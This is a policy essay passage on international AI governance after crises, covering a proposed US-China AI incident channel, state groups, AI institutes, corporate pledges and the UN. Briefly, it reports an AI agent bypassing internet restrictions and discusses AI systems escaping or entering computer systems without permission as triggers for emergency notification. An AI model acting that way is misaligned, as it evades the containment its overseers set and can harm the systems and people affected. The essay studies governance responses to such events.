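A more useful reply draws on an argument the economist Milton Friedman made about economic policy. He argued that only a crisis produces real change, but that what people then do depends on the ideas already available. For example, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China negotiated an outline of the UN at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, in 1944, before the Second World War had ended.

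The Chernobyl nuclear accident is an even closer parallel for AI. In 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days. Negotiators drew on the guidelines to write a treaty requiring early notification. The treaty moved unusually quickly. States adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later.

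Good preparation is not enough when a great power objects. American experts had worked out the ideas behind the Baruch Plan in detail, but the Soviet Union still rejected it. Drafts that governments used are also better known than those they ignored, so the history probably makes preparation look more effective than it is.

The American talks with China on AI suggest that a serious scare can sometimes move governments to act without a crisis. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese leaders supported an emergency line for AI in 2023. When negotiators met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. That November, without a disaster to prompt them, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear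 weapons. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks.

Interest returned in spring 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, an AI model with an alarming ability to break into computer systems. In May, Beijing confirmed that a formal dialogue would take place (South China Morning Post, 2026). Diplomats had already been discussing an emergency line for three years, so they did not have to invent one.

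Waiting for a larger shock to prompt reform would be a bad plan for AI. The shock would have to be serious enough to change policy but mild enough for people to recover from, and nobody can ensure that. An existential catastrophe would leave no one able to carry out reforms. Reformers can prepare drafts, tested methods and lists of contacts in case of a lesser disaster, and these would be useful even if no disaster came.

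### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments and companies can act more quickly outside the UN. The table compares four such routes by how fast they work, whom they cover, what happens to those who break the rules, and whether outsiders have reason to accept them.

| Route | Speed | Coverage | Enforcement | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China-US dialogue and incident channel | Days to announce, after years of talks; slower to set up | The two leading AI powers | None | Low outside the two countries |
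| Small groups of states | Months to years | Members, and outsiders who need their trade | Strong if members control chips or markets | Fair among members, weaker elsewhere |
| Networks of national AI institutes | Weeks or months for a joint test | Mostly richer countries, without China | Only through national law | Good on technical matters, if they publish |
| Company commitments | Days | The companies' own systems | Reputation, unless a law requires compliance | Low, since the public has no vote |

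The most important of these is the China-US arrangement. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The talks left out chip export controls, which had spoiled the 2024 meeting. The White House announced an agreement five days after the proposal. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely, although one calls the technology "SI" and the other "AI".

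The announcement left most of the work undone. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold and find technical staff. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that enters computer systems in either country without permission.

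Other experts suggested different thresholds to VOA. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should quickly be told of any threat to nuclear command systems. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning, because investigators can usually confirm a break-in before anyone knows how much damage it will do. It would also require a government to admit more often that one of its companies had lost control.

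Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could matter more than the channel, which helps only after something has gone wrong. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. At the time, Beijing was threatening to retaliate against new American limits on chips, and the two countries' trade truce was due to end in January.

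The arrangement is also fragile because the presidents want different things from it. As their September meeting began, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Xi spoke the same day of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that the summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

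Even so, the channel is worth having. If an American AI system escaped, a call from Washington could stop Beijing from mistaking it for an attack, and Beijing could do the same if a Chinese system escaped. The channel would cost very little, and neither country would have to give up its lead or let in inspectors.

### Small groups, institutes and companies

A small group can set rules that much of the world later follows. In 1989 the G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, partly because banks avoid places on its public blacklist. In 2005 the Security Council urged all UN members to apply these standards. Poorer countries complain that they had little part in writing them.

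A similar group for AI could adopt the chip restrictions that Trager and colleagues proposed. For the restrictions to work, the group would need to include the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies design or make most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk", while Trump told the leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported both remarks. Countries that share Carney's view could agree among themselves on incident reporting, and their rules would cover American companies operating in their markets.

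Existing groups, such as Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization, mostly have aims other than governing catastrophic risks. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. An open-source community would help more countries use AI but make dangerous systems harder to restrain.

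National AI institutes have more of the necessary skills. Nine national governments, including Kenya's, and the European Commission launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. Their staff can repeat one another's tests and agree on methods without waiting for a treaty. But the institutes depend on governments, whose priorities can change. Chesterman notes that within two years of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes and the summit series had replaced "safety" with "action" in its name. The Trump administration has since arranged for government experts to examine frontier models before release, but companies take part voluntarily and the method of measurement is secret, so other countries cannot learn much from the tests.

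Companies can act faster than anyone else, including any treaty body, because they can change their own systems without asking anyone. In September 2026, within days of an agent bypassing internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause most training of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

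A company can abandon a promise just as fast. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge for cases where it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A promise to pause matters most in those cases, though the change is understandable, since a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one overtake it.

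In September, six American technology companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force, but it could become useful if governments wrote its terms into law and required the auditors to publish their findings. Chesterman is sceptical of corporate support for regulation, observing that technology companies increasingly accept it in theory but oppose specific proposals.

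### Whether these routes help or replace the UN

The ban on most nuclear tests shows how an agreement among a few powers can lead to a wider one. In August 1962 Britain and the United States presented a draft treaty that would ban tests everywhere except underground. Two months later the Cuban missile crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text in Moscow in under two weeks and opened the treaty to every country. More than 100 states have joined. France and China refused and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

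The United States and China could do something similar with incident reports without having to accept a new regulator. They could publish the definition and threshold they use for their own channel and invite other countries to adopt them. The UN's AI panel could then compare incidents across countries, and the Assembly could recommend the same definition to all countries.

States agree on statements more easily than on obligations. In Shenzhen, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on that sentence in 1985, and all five permanent members of the Security Council endorsed it in 2022. More states have endorsed it over time because it doesn't require any of them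 to give up weapons.

The faster routes could also displace the UN. The two leading powers may feel that they have dealt with the problem through a private channel, and their best technical staff may have no time for a second forum. Smaller governments may join whichever group offers them cheap computing and lose interest in common limits. Once each group has its own tests and definitions, governments will find it harder to agree on a single standard.

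American policy makes displacement more likely for now, but it has changed before. In March 2024 the United States led a General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which World Politics Review described at the time as a rare expression of international consensus. Trump attacked "globalist regulation" in November 2026, but said the same day that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which cites Fox News. These positions are compatible if he wants each country to write its own rules. National rules with matching definitions would be a reasonable start and would not require the United States to accept the UN's authority.
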